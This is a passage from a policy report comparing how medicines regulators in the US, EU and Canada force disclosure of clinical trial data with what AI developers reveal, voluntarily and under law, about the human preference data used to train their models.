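The disagreement over how many results are missing helps explain the lack of enforcement. Whether the Act covers a trial can depend on details that are hard to establish from the register, so FDA staff have to study each trial's files before they can accuse its sponsor. TranspariMED blames the drafting of the law. In March, FDA staff avoided this work by searching the register for trials that looked overdue and sending automated emails, which left the recipients to check whether the law applied to them. A disclosure rule for AI could avoid the problem by tying the duty to an event that outsiders can see, such as the public release of a model.

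People also disagree about why sponsors fail to report. Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, two lawyers who write about FDA regulation, think this happens in a limited number of cases. In their experience, someone has usually missed a deadline or left the job, or the original sponsor no longer exists.

Fagan, a law professor, argues that each explanation is right for some trials. A large company with billions of dollars at stake may hide a bad result, and a large enough fine could deter it. A university team whose grant has run out may have nobody left to do the paperwork, which by one estimate takes about 40 hours. Fagan suggests paying such teams $3,000 to $5,000 for each complete upload, funded by insurers, drug companies and AI developers that want the data in bulk.

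AI developers also vary in size. A law requiring detailed records of preference data would add little to a large company's spending, but it might lead a small research group to stop releasing models. The group could use the same kind of help, or a shorter form to fill out.

The FDA's restraint is partly a choice. UAEM petitioned it to publish its pre-notices and start imposing fines. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish the pre-notices but rejected the request for fines, citing its discretion. The FDA wrote in its 2024 reply that it takes its enforcement role seriously.

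The few formal notices seem to have worked. UAEM, writing when there were only five, calls them highly successful in getting sponsors to comply. A July 2026 version of the FDA's table lists a response letter for each of the six oldest notices, dated three and a half to ten months after the notice. This is some evidence that publicly naming a sponsor can be enough to make it comply, but there are very few cases and the agency chose them.

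It is less certain whether a mass email can do the same. Till Bruckner, who founded TranspariMED, expects the March messages to get hundreds of missing results made public, because similar reminders from regulators have worked in Europe. Christopher Morten, a law professor behind the UAEM petition, worries that they may be mostly symbolic. Holly Fernandez Lynch of the University of Pennsylvania wants the agency to go straight to fines.

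### Release on request in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses medicines that companies want to sell throughout the European Union. EU law gives the public a right to see documents that EU bodies hold. But a body must refuse if release would harm a company's commercial interests, unless a stronger public interest favours disclosure. Until 2010, the agency generally refused to release unpublished trial reports and their protocols (Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk, 2023, *Clinical Trial Data Transparency in the EU*).

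In November 2010 the European Medicines Agency reversed its practice with Policy 0043. Anyone may now request, without giving a reason, clinical study reports on medicines that have been through the EU-wide procedure. Staff consult the company before releasing anything, and a requester has 15 working days to appeal against a refusal. Drug companies argued in court that competitors could exploit the reports, but the judges did not accept this as a reason to refuse access.

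Two months after the policy started, the researchers Peter Doshi and Tom Jefferson used it to request the study reports on the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) for a review of the evidence. *Open data 5 years on* (Doshi and Jefferson, 2016) describes what happened to that request and 11 others they made up to May 2015. The table shows six of the 12 requests.

| Date of request | Documents requested | Pages received | Batches | Pages per batch | Weeks to last delivery |
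|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011 | 31 study reports on oseltamivir (16 received) | 25,453 | 4 | 6,363 | 17 |
| October 2011 | 4 study reports on two flu vaccines, with regulators' comments and records | 14,030 | 4 | 3,508 | 186 |
| February 2013 | Sections of 97 study reports on antibiotics | 15,302 | 21 | 729 | 112 |
| 4 April 2014 | 3 study reports on adalimumab, an anti-inflammatory drug | 20,793 | 12 | 1,733 | 49 |
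| 16 April 2014 | 3 study reports on bedaquiline, an antibiotic, with committee papers | 7,315 | 10 | 732 | 49 |
| May 2014 | 43 study reports on two vaccines and an antiviral | 6,355 | 22 | 289 | 47, still unfinished |

The first request brought 16 reports in four months, with nothing blacked out. No later request of similar size went as smoothly. Before 2013 the agency never split a release into more than five batches, but after that large releases came in 10 to 22 batches. For the nine requests completed by June 2015, the median time from request to last delivery was 43 weeks.

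The agency at first refused four of the 12 requests, for reasons such as an ongoing court case, but granted three of them after an appeal. One of the three was for a single analysis of oseltamivir. The agency took ten weeks to refuse it, and the 318 pages arrived in week 43.

These are the experiences of two persistent people, whose requests differed in size and difficulty. Early requests were not always handled quickly, since their second, made in 2011, took more than three and a half years. But the agency's totals also suggest a slowdown. In the first two years it received about 20 requests and released about 70,000 pages a month. In the following six months, requests nearly doubled and output fell to 44,000 pages. In September 2013 the agency created a team of 12 full-time staff to replace five people who had handled requests alongside other work, yet Doshi and Jefferson waited almost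 a year for their 2014 documents.

Small batches also made more work for the researchers, who had to reassemble study reports whose parts could arrive months apart. The 15-day limit for appeals left little time to check whether the redactions in each batch were reasonable. Ten of the 12 requests needed further correspondence because a trial could have up to four different identifiers and the agency published no list of the reports it held. Doshi and Jefferson recommend a public list. People asking for preference data would need one even more, since outsiders rarely know which datasets a developer has collected.

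Despite the delays, Doshi and Jefferson judged that eight of their 12 requests had produced everything they asked for, and they still firmly supported the policy.

More recent figures show that waiting is still the main obstacle. According to EMA's *Annexes to the annual report of the European Medicines Agency 2025* (2026), the agency received 732 requests for documents in 2025 and closed 475. It refused only 14 outright, ten of them to protect commercial interests. But it had not started on 421 requests, almost 11 months of work at the 2025 pace. In another 81 cases the requester withdrew or did not answer a question from the agency, and some may have given up. The agency released 207,730 pages, about 17,000 a month, which is a quarter of the early rate. Its newer policy of publishing documents without a request may explain part of that fall.

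Drug companies made 336 of the 732 requests, and universities and research institutes made 137. If AI developers had to answer anyone's requests for preference data, many would probably come from their competitors.

### Publication without a request

Under Policy 0070, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes clinical documents without waiting for a request. According to EMA's *Clinical data publication*, the policy covers applications for EU-wide approval submitted from 1 January 2015, and applications for new uses or new forms of an approved medicine from 1 July 2015. The agency publishes the documents whether the application succeeds, fails or is withdrawn. Otherwise, a company could keep its worst results secret by withdrawing its application.

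Each package contains an overview and summaries of the evidence, then the clinical study reports. The reports come with the trial protocol, a blank copy of the form investigators used for each patient, and an account of the statistical methods. The company proposes redactions and the agency reviews them. The agency should publish the package within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on approval, or within 150 days of a withdrawal. Anyone can read the documents after opening an account and accepting terms that forbid commercial use.

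The first documents appeared on 20 October 2016, and within a year the agency had published the files for 50 medicines. The agency originally planned to release anonymised individual participant data as well, in a second phase. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk wrote in 2023 that this phase had not started, and the agency's current list of what it publishes does not include such data.

In 2018, as it prepared to move from London to Amsterdam because of Brexit, the European Medicines Agency suspended Policy 0070. It published data on COVID-19 medicines and vaccines during the pandemic, but did not resume publication for other medicines until 2023. The agency could suspend the policy because it had created it. The public's right to request documents came from EU law, so that older, slower route remained open throughout.

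The agency resumed publication in stages, starting with medicines that contain a new active substance and received its scientific committee's opinion from September 2023 onwards. The first packages appeared in January 2024. *Clinical data publication* (Quigley, 2024), a presentation by the head of the agency's publication team, proposed expanding this from the second quarter of 2025 to nearly all new applications, including failed and withdrawn ones, and to major extensions of a medicine's approved uses. The expansion would exclude generic medicines and biosimilars, which are close copies of existing products.

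That still left the files that had built up during the suspension. Quigley considered working through them in order, but thought this would take a lot of staff time and might not reach the documents people wanted soon enough. Quigley instead favoured publishing an old file when somebody requests it. A researcher interested in a medicine from those years may therefore have to ask for documents that the agency would have published automatically a few years earlier or later.

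In 2025 the agency published 5,370 documents with 2,439,274 pages, from 92 regulatory procedures. Clinical study reports and related files made up about 98% of the pages. The total is nearly 12 times what the agency released on request that year, and more than the roughly two million pages it released on request in the first five years of Policy 0043. Preparing a document once for everyone seems far more productive than answering requests one at a time, although a page count does not measure how many pages people read.

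### The EU Clinical Trials Regulation

Both of the European agency's policies depend on a company applying for approval. Many trials never lead to an application, because the drug fails or a university ran the trial with no plan to sell anything. The EU Clinical Trials Regulation, which took effect on 31 January 2022, covers these trials too. EMA's *Key achievements in 2025* notes that every clinical trial in the EU has been subject to it since 31 January 2025.

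The sponsor of a trial must post a summary of the results and a lay summary on a public EU website within a year of the trial's end. If the medicine is later approved, the company must also post the clinical study report, according to Informa Connect. Sponsors may include individual participant data but don't have to. The European Medicines Agency revised the website's rules in 2024. Citeline's *EMA Amends Clinical Trial Disclosure Rules To Support Meaningful Transparency* describes the change as releasing important documents, such as protocols, earlier in return for releasing fewer documents overall.

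The first compliance figures were poor. Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* describes a study of the first 234 trials with results due. Of these, 116 had reported on time, 20 had reported late, and 98 had no substantive results on the website. The website holds more than 8,400 trials, so these early ones may not be typical, and some sponsors were probably still learning the system.

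Bruckner's team also opened the files and found 47 supposed results documents that left out a main outcome, the number of participants, or both. Some did not make clear whether the trial had recruited anyone. A law on preference data could fail in the same way if it required a "summary" without specifying what the summary must contain. A developer could then comply by uploading a page of general remarks about its annotators.

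Responsibility for enforcing the Regulation is divided. EMA's *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026), a reply to health groups that had complained about missing results, explains that national governments supervise the trials, the European Commission oversees how those governments apply the law, and EMA runs the website. National regulators can impose fines, and Bruckner is waiting to see which will do so first. For now, the authorities are sending email reminders and have built a tool that tracks late results by country. They also plan to publish quarterly counts of trials with results.

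### Canada and the American exception

Health Canada, the Canadian regulator, used to treat the clinical data in a company's application as confidential business information. Canadian law allows the government to specify by regulation when such information stops being confidential. Health Canada proposed to use this power in 2017, and its programme to publish the data began in 2019.

Under the proposal, most clinical information stops being confidential once Health Canada makes a final decision on a drug or medical device. Companies can ask to keep some details secret, such as results they need for ongoing development, but they have to justify each redaction. The proposal covers both old and new applications and limits use of the documents to non-commercial purposes. Because confidentiality ends at a set point, officials do not have to decide for every report whether the whole document is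 a business secret.

The FDA receives the same kinds of study reports as its European and Canadian counterparts, but has mostly kept them secret. Doshi and Jefferson wrote in 2016 that the FDA treated nearly all of them as confidential commercial information, which US freedom of information law lets agencies withhold. An American researcher could therefore ask the European agency for a report that the FDA would not release.

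The FDA has recently become more open about its decisions. BioSpace's *FDA asks 2,200 drug developers to make trial results public* reports that in July 2025 the agency published more than 200 complete response letters, in which it explains to companies why it will not approve a product in its current form. RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* lists a planned rule that would let the agency release such letters proactively. The letters can show that a company's public account of a rejection was incomplete. But they are far shorter than a clinical study report, and readers cannot use them to check a trial in detail.

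### Approval as leverage

The European and Canadian programmes work because a company cannot sell a new medicine without approval, and cannot get approval without giving the regulator detailed evidence. The regulator therefore already has the reports before any dispute about publication begins. A company can dispute particular redactions, but the reports cannot go missing because it lost them or forgot to upload them, as happens with the public registers.

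The FDA's practice shows that a regulator that has the documents also needs the legal authority to release them and the willingness to use that authority. In Europe, the authority came from a general right to see official documents, not one written specifically for medicines. In Canada, it came from a power to redefine confidential business information.

A regulator also cannot publish evidence it never asked for. In July 2020 Health Canada gave conditional approval to remdesivir, an antiviral drug, for treating COVID-19. Edmonds, MacGregor and colleagues (2020) reported in *Transparency too little, too late?* that the manufacturer had not yet provided clinical study reports for any of its COVID-19 trials of the drug. They worried that faster approvals would leave the regulator with little to release. They also argued that publication after approval comes too late for people who take part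 in trials or use a drug before then, and that Health Canada should start releasing information during a product's development.

Preference data normally stay with the developer and its annotation vendor. A law could require developers to post the data, or a summary, on a public register, but the American and European registers suggest that many would report late or not at all unless someone checked. It could instead require developers to give the records to a public body before releasing a model, and let that body delay the release if they refused. This would be closer to the arrangement behind the European and Canadian publications, but it would give government a much larger role in AI than running a register would.

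## What AI developers disclose today, by choice and by law

AI developers publish much more about how they want their models to behave than about the data they use to produce that behaviour. A company may release a long model specification but only one vague sentence about human feedback. A few developers have published preference records, mostly from research projects or for smaller models. Recent laws in Europe and the United States have changed this only slightly. Some cover preference data as one kind of training data among many, but none of the main ones requires developers to publish the records.

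### From a sentence to a dataset

The briefest disclosures are only a sentence or two long. In a notice about model training, Anthropic explains that human reviewers evaluate several responses to a prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. OpenAI's system card for its 2025 model o3, a report on the model's training, tests and risks, lists among the model's data sources information that "our users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate", according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Readers learn from these sentences that people took part, but not who they were or what instructions they followed.

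Model specifications are longer and more useful. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude set out principles, priorities and hard cases in detail.

Developers publish annotator guidelines far less often. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviewed the public documents on six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Only OpenAI had shared its full guidelines, for InstructGPT. It also described the 40 or so contractors who applied them. Just over half lived in Southeast Asia and 17% in the United States, and three quarters were under 35.

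The InstructGPT documents show that OpenAI told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first when judging responses for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when judging the finished model. Few readers of a specification would have guessed this difference. OpenAI explained it openly but did not publish the annotators' comparisons.

Some developers have released part of their preference data. In 2022 Anthropic published HH-RLHF, a set of about 160,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness. Chalkidis found no other published preference data from any of the six families. The HH-RLHF annotators all lived in the United States, and Anthropic mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. In the sessions on harm, they tried to provoke the model and then picked the *more* harmful of two responses, so anyone using the data needs to read the accompanying paper to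 know what the choices mean. The data come from research that preceded the first Claude model and may or may not resemble what Anthropic uses now.

OpenAI released comparisons from two projects that preceded InstructGPT, including about 179,000 judgments of summaries. It has also published data from its 2025 comparison of public views with its Model Spec. These datasets are good evidence of what the participants wanted, but they are not the records OpenAI used to train a particular version of ChatGPT.

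Companies that keep their own data secret still benefit from what others publish. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2 and released none of them. While collecting them, it used public data from Anthropic, OpenAI and others to start training its reward models.

Two recent datasets disclose more. NVIDIA published its annotator guidelines along with the human judgments in HelpSteer3. Dolci, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), contains the individual preferred and rejected responses used to train Olmo 3. Ai2 (2026) also publishes the training recipes and copies of the model saved at intermediate stages, so outsiders can rerun a stage of training with some of the data changed. They cannot do this with HH-RLHF and Claude, because Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

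| Level of disclosure | Example | What an outsider can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence | OpenAI's system card for o3 | People supplied some of the data |
| Model specification | OpenAI's Model Spec, Anthropic's constitution | How the developer wants the model to behave |
| Annotator guidelines | OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT | Which qualities annotators had to put first |
| Part of the data, or data from a side project | Anthropic's HH-RLHF, OpenAI's public-input data | What some people preferred, but not what shaped a current product |
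| A full dataset of human judgments | NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 | The judgments, the reasons for them and the guidelines |
| A full dataset with the model and training recipe | Ai2's Dolci and Olmo 3 | How particular records change a model |

### Open preference data without human preferences

Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Dolci's preference data is open, but it contains few if any human preferences, because the Olmo developers relied on pairs of large and small models and on a GPT judge. People can use Dolci to study how preference training changes a model, but not to find out what annotators thought or how they applied their guidelines.

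HelpSteer3 is harder to reconcile with Lambert's statement, because its judgments come from people and NVIDIA has described how it collected them. Lambert names the HelpSteer series as the largest recent release of this kind. His statement may still hold if "fully open" means releasing every judgment, since NVIDIA removed those that differed most from the rest, or if he means all the human preference data behind a particular model. On a looser reading, HelpSteer3 is close to an exception.

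Lambert also suggests that such datasets are rare because vendors restrict publication and because the cost of human data leads many new teams to use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead. As a result, the developers most willing to publish often have the least human data.

AI models are usually called "open" when people can download their weights, even if the developers don't describe the training data. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, asks for an account of that data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included one.

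### What the largest companies leave out

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual score of how much AI companies disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about their main models. The average was 41 points. The table shows scores for six of the companies in three areas. "Behaviour policy" includes what a model may and may not do. "Data acquisition" covers where the training data came from, and "data properties" covers the data's size, make-up and whether any outsider can see it.

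| Company | Behaviour policy | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Anthropic | 100% | 25% | 0% |
| Google | 75% | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 75% | 33% | 20% |
| OpenAI | 75% | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Average of all 13 | 67% | 31% | 15% |

Each percentage is based on only four to twelve questions, so a difference of a few points between two companies means little. But the gap between behaviour policy and data is large, and it appears at every company in the table except IBM.

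Three questions deal directly with human annotation. They cover the main sources of new human data, the instructions annotators received, and annotators' pay, location and legal protection. OpenAI scored zero on all three for o3, as it did on the sources of its AI-generated data and on giving any outside party access to its training data.

The questions were undemanding. They covered only the five largest sources of each kind, and a company could earn the point on pay and conditions by saying it did not know them. Across the index, a company could usually earn a point by explaining that a contract barred it from answering. OpenAI's entries read "Not disclosed".

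IBM's perfect scores on data show that a company can answer such questions and stay in business. Wan and colleagues conclude that low scores mostly reflect each company's own priorities, although they also think copyright lawsuits discourage openness about data. IBM is in an easier position than most because its model cost an estimated $10 million to build and the company sells to businesses that want to know what they are buying. A perfect score also doesn't mean that IBM has published its preference records, because a company can satisfy the question on outside access by naming one independent organisation that can see the data.

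Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. This overstates the decline, because the researchers replaced more than half of the questions and made others stricter. The share of invited companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% to 30%, which is a better sign that companies are losing interest. NVIDIA was among those that declined, so the index leaves out one of the largest publishers of human preference data.

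Chalkidis found a similar decline using a different method. He asked ten questions about each model family, such as who chose the model's objectives, how the developer selected annotators and whether it filtered their judgments, and graded the depth of the answers. He found good answers to many of the questions only in the early documents on GPT, Claude and Llama, from 2022 and 2023. Later documents mostly report test results and new abilities. For Google's Gemma, almost all he could find was that the company had collected pairs of preferences from human raters.

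Commercial secrecy is one explanation for this. Chalkidis suggests others: developers have turned their attention to reasoning, they may have had little new to report about annotation, and they rely more on AI feedback. If AI feedback is the reason, developers could fairly say less about annotators, but they should still say something about the AI model that replaced them. His survey is a single-author working paper covering documents up to September 2025, so he may have missed some, and later ones may be better.

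A third study, *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026), covers only OpenAI. It compares the company's collection of human feedback with survey research, using technical reports, system cards and product documents from 2017 onwards. Survey researchers have to define whose views a survey covers, choose people accordingly, and combine the answers in a way that others can defend or criticize. D'Alonzo and colleagues find that current practice falls short of these standards, and conclude that developers disclose too little for outsiders to judge how well a model reflects people who disagree with each other. Their comparison suggests a moderate form of disclosure, because polling companies routinely publish their sampling method and question wording without releasing each person's answers.

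### What the laws cover

Lawmakers wrote most AI disclosure laws with copyright, privacy or catastrophic accidents in mind. The table shows to what extent each law covers preference data.

| Law or rule | Does it cover preference data? | What the developer must provide | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, public summary | Yes, as part of all training data | A general description, with no separate entry for preferences | The public |
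| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Yes | How it obtained, selected and annotated data | EU and national authorities, on request |
| California, AB 2013 | Yes, where the data serve to fine-tune a model | A high-level summary of the datasets, including types of label | The public |
| California, SB 53 | No | A safety framework and a short report on each new model | The public; some reports go only to the state |
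| New York, RAISE Act | No | Similar to SB 53 | The public and the state |
| US federal purchasing rules | Indirectly | Documents showing that a model is ideologically neutral | The agency that buys the model |

### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to publish a summary of the content they used for training. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires the summary to cover every stage of training, including post-training and alignment, so it must cover preference data. Developers of open-source models must publish a summary too.

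The Commission deliberately kept the required detail low to protect confidential information about data sources and about exactly how developers select their data and train their models. The form has sections for public datasets, licensed and other private datasets, web pages, user data, AI-generated data and anything else, but none for human feedback. A developer could reasonably put annotators' judgments under private datasets or "other", users' clicks under user data, and an AI judge's verdicts under AI-generated data. If a private dataset from a vendor is not publicly known, the developer only has to describe it in general terms.

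The form also doesn't show how much preference data a developer used. For text, the developer ticks one of three size ranges, the highest of which begins at 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). If each of the 233,319 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues collected for Meta ran to 1,000 tokens, the whole set would be about 0.002% of 10 trillion. A developer in the highest range could collect a hundred times as much preference data, or none, and still tick the same box.

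The purposes of the summary help to explain this. The Commission begins with copyright holders, who mainly need to know where text came from so they can tell whether a developer used their work, and goes on to privacy, discrimination, research and competition. The intended readers include researchers who want to assess a model's limitations. But unlike copyright holders, people interested in a model's values need to know which responses the developer rewarded.

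OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is an example of the completed form. OpenAI completed it on 2 September 2026, the day before the model went on sale in the EU. The summary mentions neither preferences nor human feedback. In the closest entry, OpenAI says that it and its vendors "create data to help our models improve on a wide variety of tasks", and gives the example of experienced professionals who created data about office work. In the section on user data, OpenAI says it may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, its programming tool, subject to their privacy settings.

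The section on AI-generated data is more specific. OpenAI names three of its earlier models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, as sources, and says it also uses specialised internal and outside models to produce examples for purposes that include safety. It does not explain whether any of these models also judged responses, which would have given them a role in deciding what counts as a good answer.

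A summary like this would not have revealed the new use of users' clicks in the GPT-4o update, because the sentence about training on people's interactions would have been equally accurate before and after the change.

Other developers' summaries seem no better. When enforcement began in August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries and believed that 20 more were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). It graded most of those it found C for transparency and between C− and D for usefulness. Many were hard to find, and some covered a whole family of models. Only one came from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. The lab judged the summaries against the Act and the Commission's notice, with particular attention to copyright, so a developer could earn an A and still reveal almost nothing about its preference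 data.

The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and order changes. It can also impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These fines are much larger than US fines for failing to report trial results, but they can only enforce disclosure of the information the form requires.

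The duty may not apply to companies that adapt another developer's model. The Commission treats such a company as the developer of a new model only if the changes are large enough, and its guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original. Preference training usually takes far less than that. A company could therefore train an open model to express quite different political views and offer it to the public in Europe without having to publish a summary of the data that changed it.

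### What European authorities can ask for

The AI Act also requires developers to keep more detailed technical documentation on each general-purpose model, including how they obtained, selected and cleaned their data. They must give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request, but need not publish it. Open-source models are exempt unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

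A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, turns this duty into a standard form. On it, developers describe how they obtained and selected their data, including the methods and resources they used to annotate them. They also state what the model is designed to optimise for and why they made their main design choices. This is the closest EU law comes to requiring developers to disclose their annotator guidelines. A full answer would include those guidelines, the number of annotators and the rules for discarding judgments. But a developer could instead write a paragraph in general terms, and outsiders could not tell which it had done.

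The code encourages developers to consider publishing some of this documentation but does not require it. Wan and colleagues expected that some might do so to please the regulator. By the end of 2025, seven of the 13 companies in their index had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. xAI had signed part of it, and Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, AI21 Labs and Midjourney had not signed. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act, but they can show their compliance in other ways.

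### California and New York

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites. The legislature defined training to include fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, so the law probably covers preference data. Developers must summarize their datasets at a high level, including the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, the purpose of the data and any cleaning or other changes. They must also disclose whether they bought or licensed the data and whether they used AI-generated data.

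One requirement is that developers describe the types of labels in any labeled dataset. This covers preference data, since every preference record has a label by definition. But a developer could satisfy the requirement by writing "human preference labels", without explaining what annotators were told to prefer.

AB 2013 is also better suited than EU law to changes in a model that is already on sale. Developers must update their documentation when they release a substantial modification, which can include the results of retraining or fine-tuning. An update like the one to GPT-4o could qualify if it materially changed how the model worked. The developer might then have to disclose that it had added a dataset of user feedback.

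In practice, developers have written little. Johnston's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* argues that Anthropic and its competitors are not taking the law seriously, and notes that Anthropic's filing had the headings and bullet points typical of documents written by Claude. Style alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since a company can check a text that its model drafted. A more basic problem is that AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so the state would have to rely on general consumer law to punish a poor filing. xAI has also challenged the statute in court.

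California's other law, SB 53, addresses catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It covers developers of the models that take the most computing power to train. The largest developers must publish a framework for managing these risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and release a short report with each new model, covering its intended uses and their assessment of catastrophic risk. The law does not require developers to disclose what data shaped the model's values.

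SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own framework, with fines of up to $1 million. It has no similar rule for model specifications. If a company publishes a specification that discourages flattery and then trains its model on data that reward flattery, SB 53 does not protect the people the model flatters. Extending the rule to specifications would be a fairly small change, and it would give the state a reason to examine preference data, where it would find the evidence.

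New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and it creates an office to oversee those developers. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with the legislature to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it does not cover training data.

### Ideological neutrality in federal purchasing

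The American rule that deals most directly with a model's values applies only to companies that sell to the federal government. In July 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that seek the truth and are ideologically neutral. The order bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

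Preference data and annotator guidelines are obvious places to look for such an intention. If a company had told annotators to favour one party's view of immigration, the guidelines would contain that instruction and the preference data would reflect it. But the order lets companies show compliance by disclosing a model's standing instructions, its specification, test results or other documents. It also tells officials to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights and other sensitive technical data.

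The Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing rules for federal agencies, issued guidance on buying AI models in December 2025. At a minimum, agencies should obtain the acceptable use policy, a model or system card, user guides and a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for more, including a description of training steps that affect the model's outputs. An agency could use this provision to ask about preference data, but the public would not automatically see the response.

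These rules therefore rely heavily on behavioural testing and the company's own account. That may be enough to catch a model that openly favours one party, but it is weak evidence of intention, because a model can lean one way by accident, as happened with the models that Bhatia and colleagues trained on ordinary chat logs. A company accused of intentional bias might want to publish its guidelines in its own defence.

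### What authorities receive before a release

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer in the EU or the United States does not need a regulator's approval to release its product, and no authority there routinely receives preference data before release.

The AI Office comes closer than any American body. Under the safety chapter of the code of practice, developers of the most advanced models give the office a report on each model by the time it goes on the market, or in some cases shortly afterwards. The report describes in general terms how they trained the model and on what data. It also includes the model specification, which several of the companies publish anyway. The office would have to make a separate request to learn more.

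Government institutes in the United States and Britain test the behavior and capabilities of some models before release, under voluntary agreements with the developers. Like medicines regulators, the institutes get early access to the product, but they do not get the records of how the model was trained.

China has gone further with annotator guidelines. Since 2023, companies have had to submit them to the internet regulator when registering a chatbot, which they must do before offering it to the Chinese public. Officials can also require companies to explain the source and size of their training data. Hundreds of services have registered, which shows that regulators can collect guidelines before launch, even in a fast-moving industry.

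However, the Chinese system is a poor model for public disclosure. The regulator does not publish the annotation rules, and the same regulations require a chatbot's answers to uphold "core socialist values". Officials who read the annotation rules before launch can insist on changes, and users cannot find out what was changed.

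## What counts as a trade secret and who must prove it

A law that required developers to publish preference data would almost certainly make an exception for trade secrets. How much the public saw would then depend on how the law defined a trade secret and who had to prove that publication would do harm. Drug companies and regulators have fought over both points in European courts since 2013. The argument extended to AI in December 2025, when xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued California over its training data law.

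### The European definition

The European Medicines Agency treats a detail in a clinical report as commercially confidential if it is not already public and its release may undermine the company's legitimate economic interest. The agency assumes that clinical data, with limited exceptions, do not meet this definition. A company that wants to withhold a passage has to justify the request, and the agency can reject the justification.

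Companies have withheld little information this way. Under Policy 0070, the agency publishes clinical reports without waiting for a request. In the policy's first year, redactions for commercial confidentiality amounted to 0.01% of the pages, according to Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk. This suggests that when companies have to explain each claim of secrecy, they either make few claims or lose most of them. But a single page can hold the detail that a researcher needs, so companies may still have withheld something important.

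The definition still leaves room for dispute because it does not specify how likely or how large the harm must be. Zemła-Pacud and Lenarczyk cite the legal scholar Daria Kim, who concluded that the lack of a clear test leaves everyone without legal certainty. National regulators, which approve some medicines for a single country, have reached different answers. A study from 2018 and 2019 found that the German, Finnish and Polish regulators refused to release clinical study reports on grounds of confidentiality, although the European agency was releasing similar reports.

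### Two suits that ended without a ruling

In 2013, InterMune and AbbVie became the first companies to sue the agency over its new openness. Rival companies had requested documents on InterMune's lung drug pirfenidone and trial reports on AbbVie's adalimumab, one of the world's best-selling medicines, and the agency had decided to release them.

In April 2013 the president of the General Court, the EU's lower court, ordered the agency to hold the documents back until the judges had decided. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the higher court, overturned those orders in November and sent the matter back. AbbVie withdrew its suit in April 2014 after agreeing on redactions with the agency, and InterMune later dropped its case. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU bodies, then opened an inquiry into the redactions in the AbbVie reports.

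These settlements left the main legal question open. They also let a company and the agency negotiate in private what the public could read about adalimumab, which is why the Ombudsman's inquiry mattered.

### The 2020 rulings

The question arose again with PTC Therapeutics, which makes Translarna, a treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. Jacobacci's *CJEU, C-175/18 P* explains that another drug company had asked for a study report on the medicine, and the agency decided to release it with some passages blacked out. PTC argued that the whole report should count as confidential from the start. In a parallel case, MSD Animal Health made the same argument about toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine.

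A general presumption of this kind would have let the agency refuse a request without examining the report, and the person asking would have had to explain why this report was an exception. The General Court (2018) found that no such presumption applied to PTC's report, and PTC appealed.

An advocate general, who gives the Court of Justice a non-binding opinion before it decides, sided with the companies, which surprised many observers (Bore, 2020, *CJEU rejects presumption of confidentiality of documents*). On 22 January 2020 the Court disagreed and upheld both of the agency's decisions. According to the law firm Van Bael & Bellis, the Court ruled that the agency had no duty to presume that the reports were confidential.

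According to the CJEU's press release on the rulings (2020), the burden is on whoever objects to publication to explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data whose release would harm their commercial interests. A general statement that rivals would benefit is not enough. The company must show how releasing particular information would specifically and actually undermine its interests, and the risk must be reasonably foreseeable, not purely hypothetical. If the company succeeds, the agency must withhold the information unless the person requesting it shows an overriding public interest in its release.

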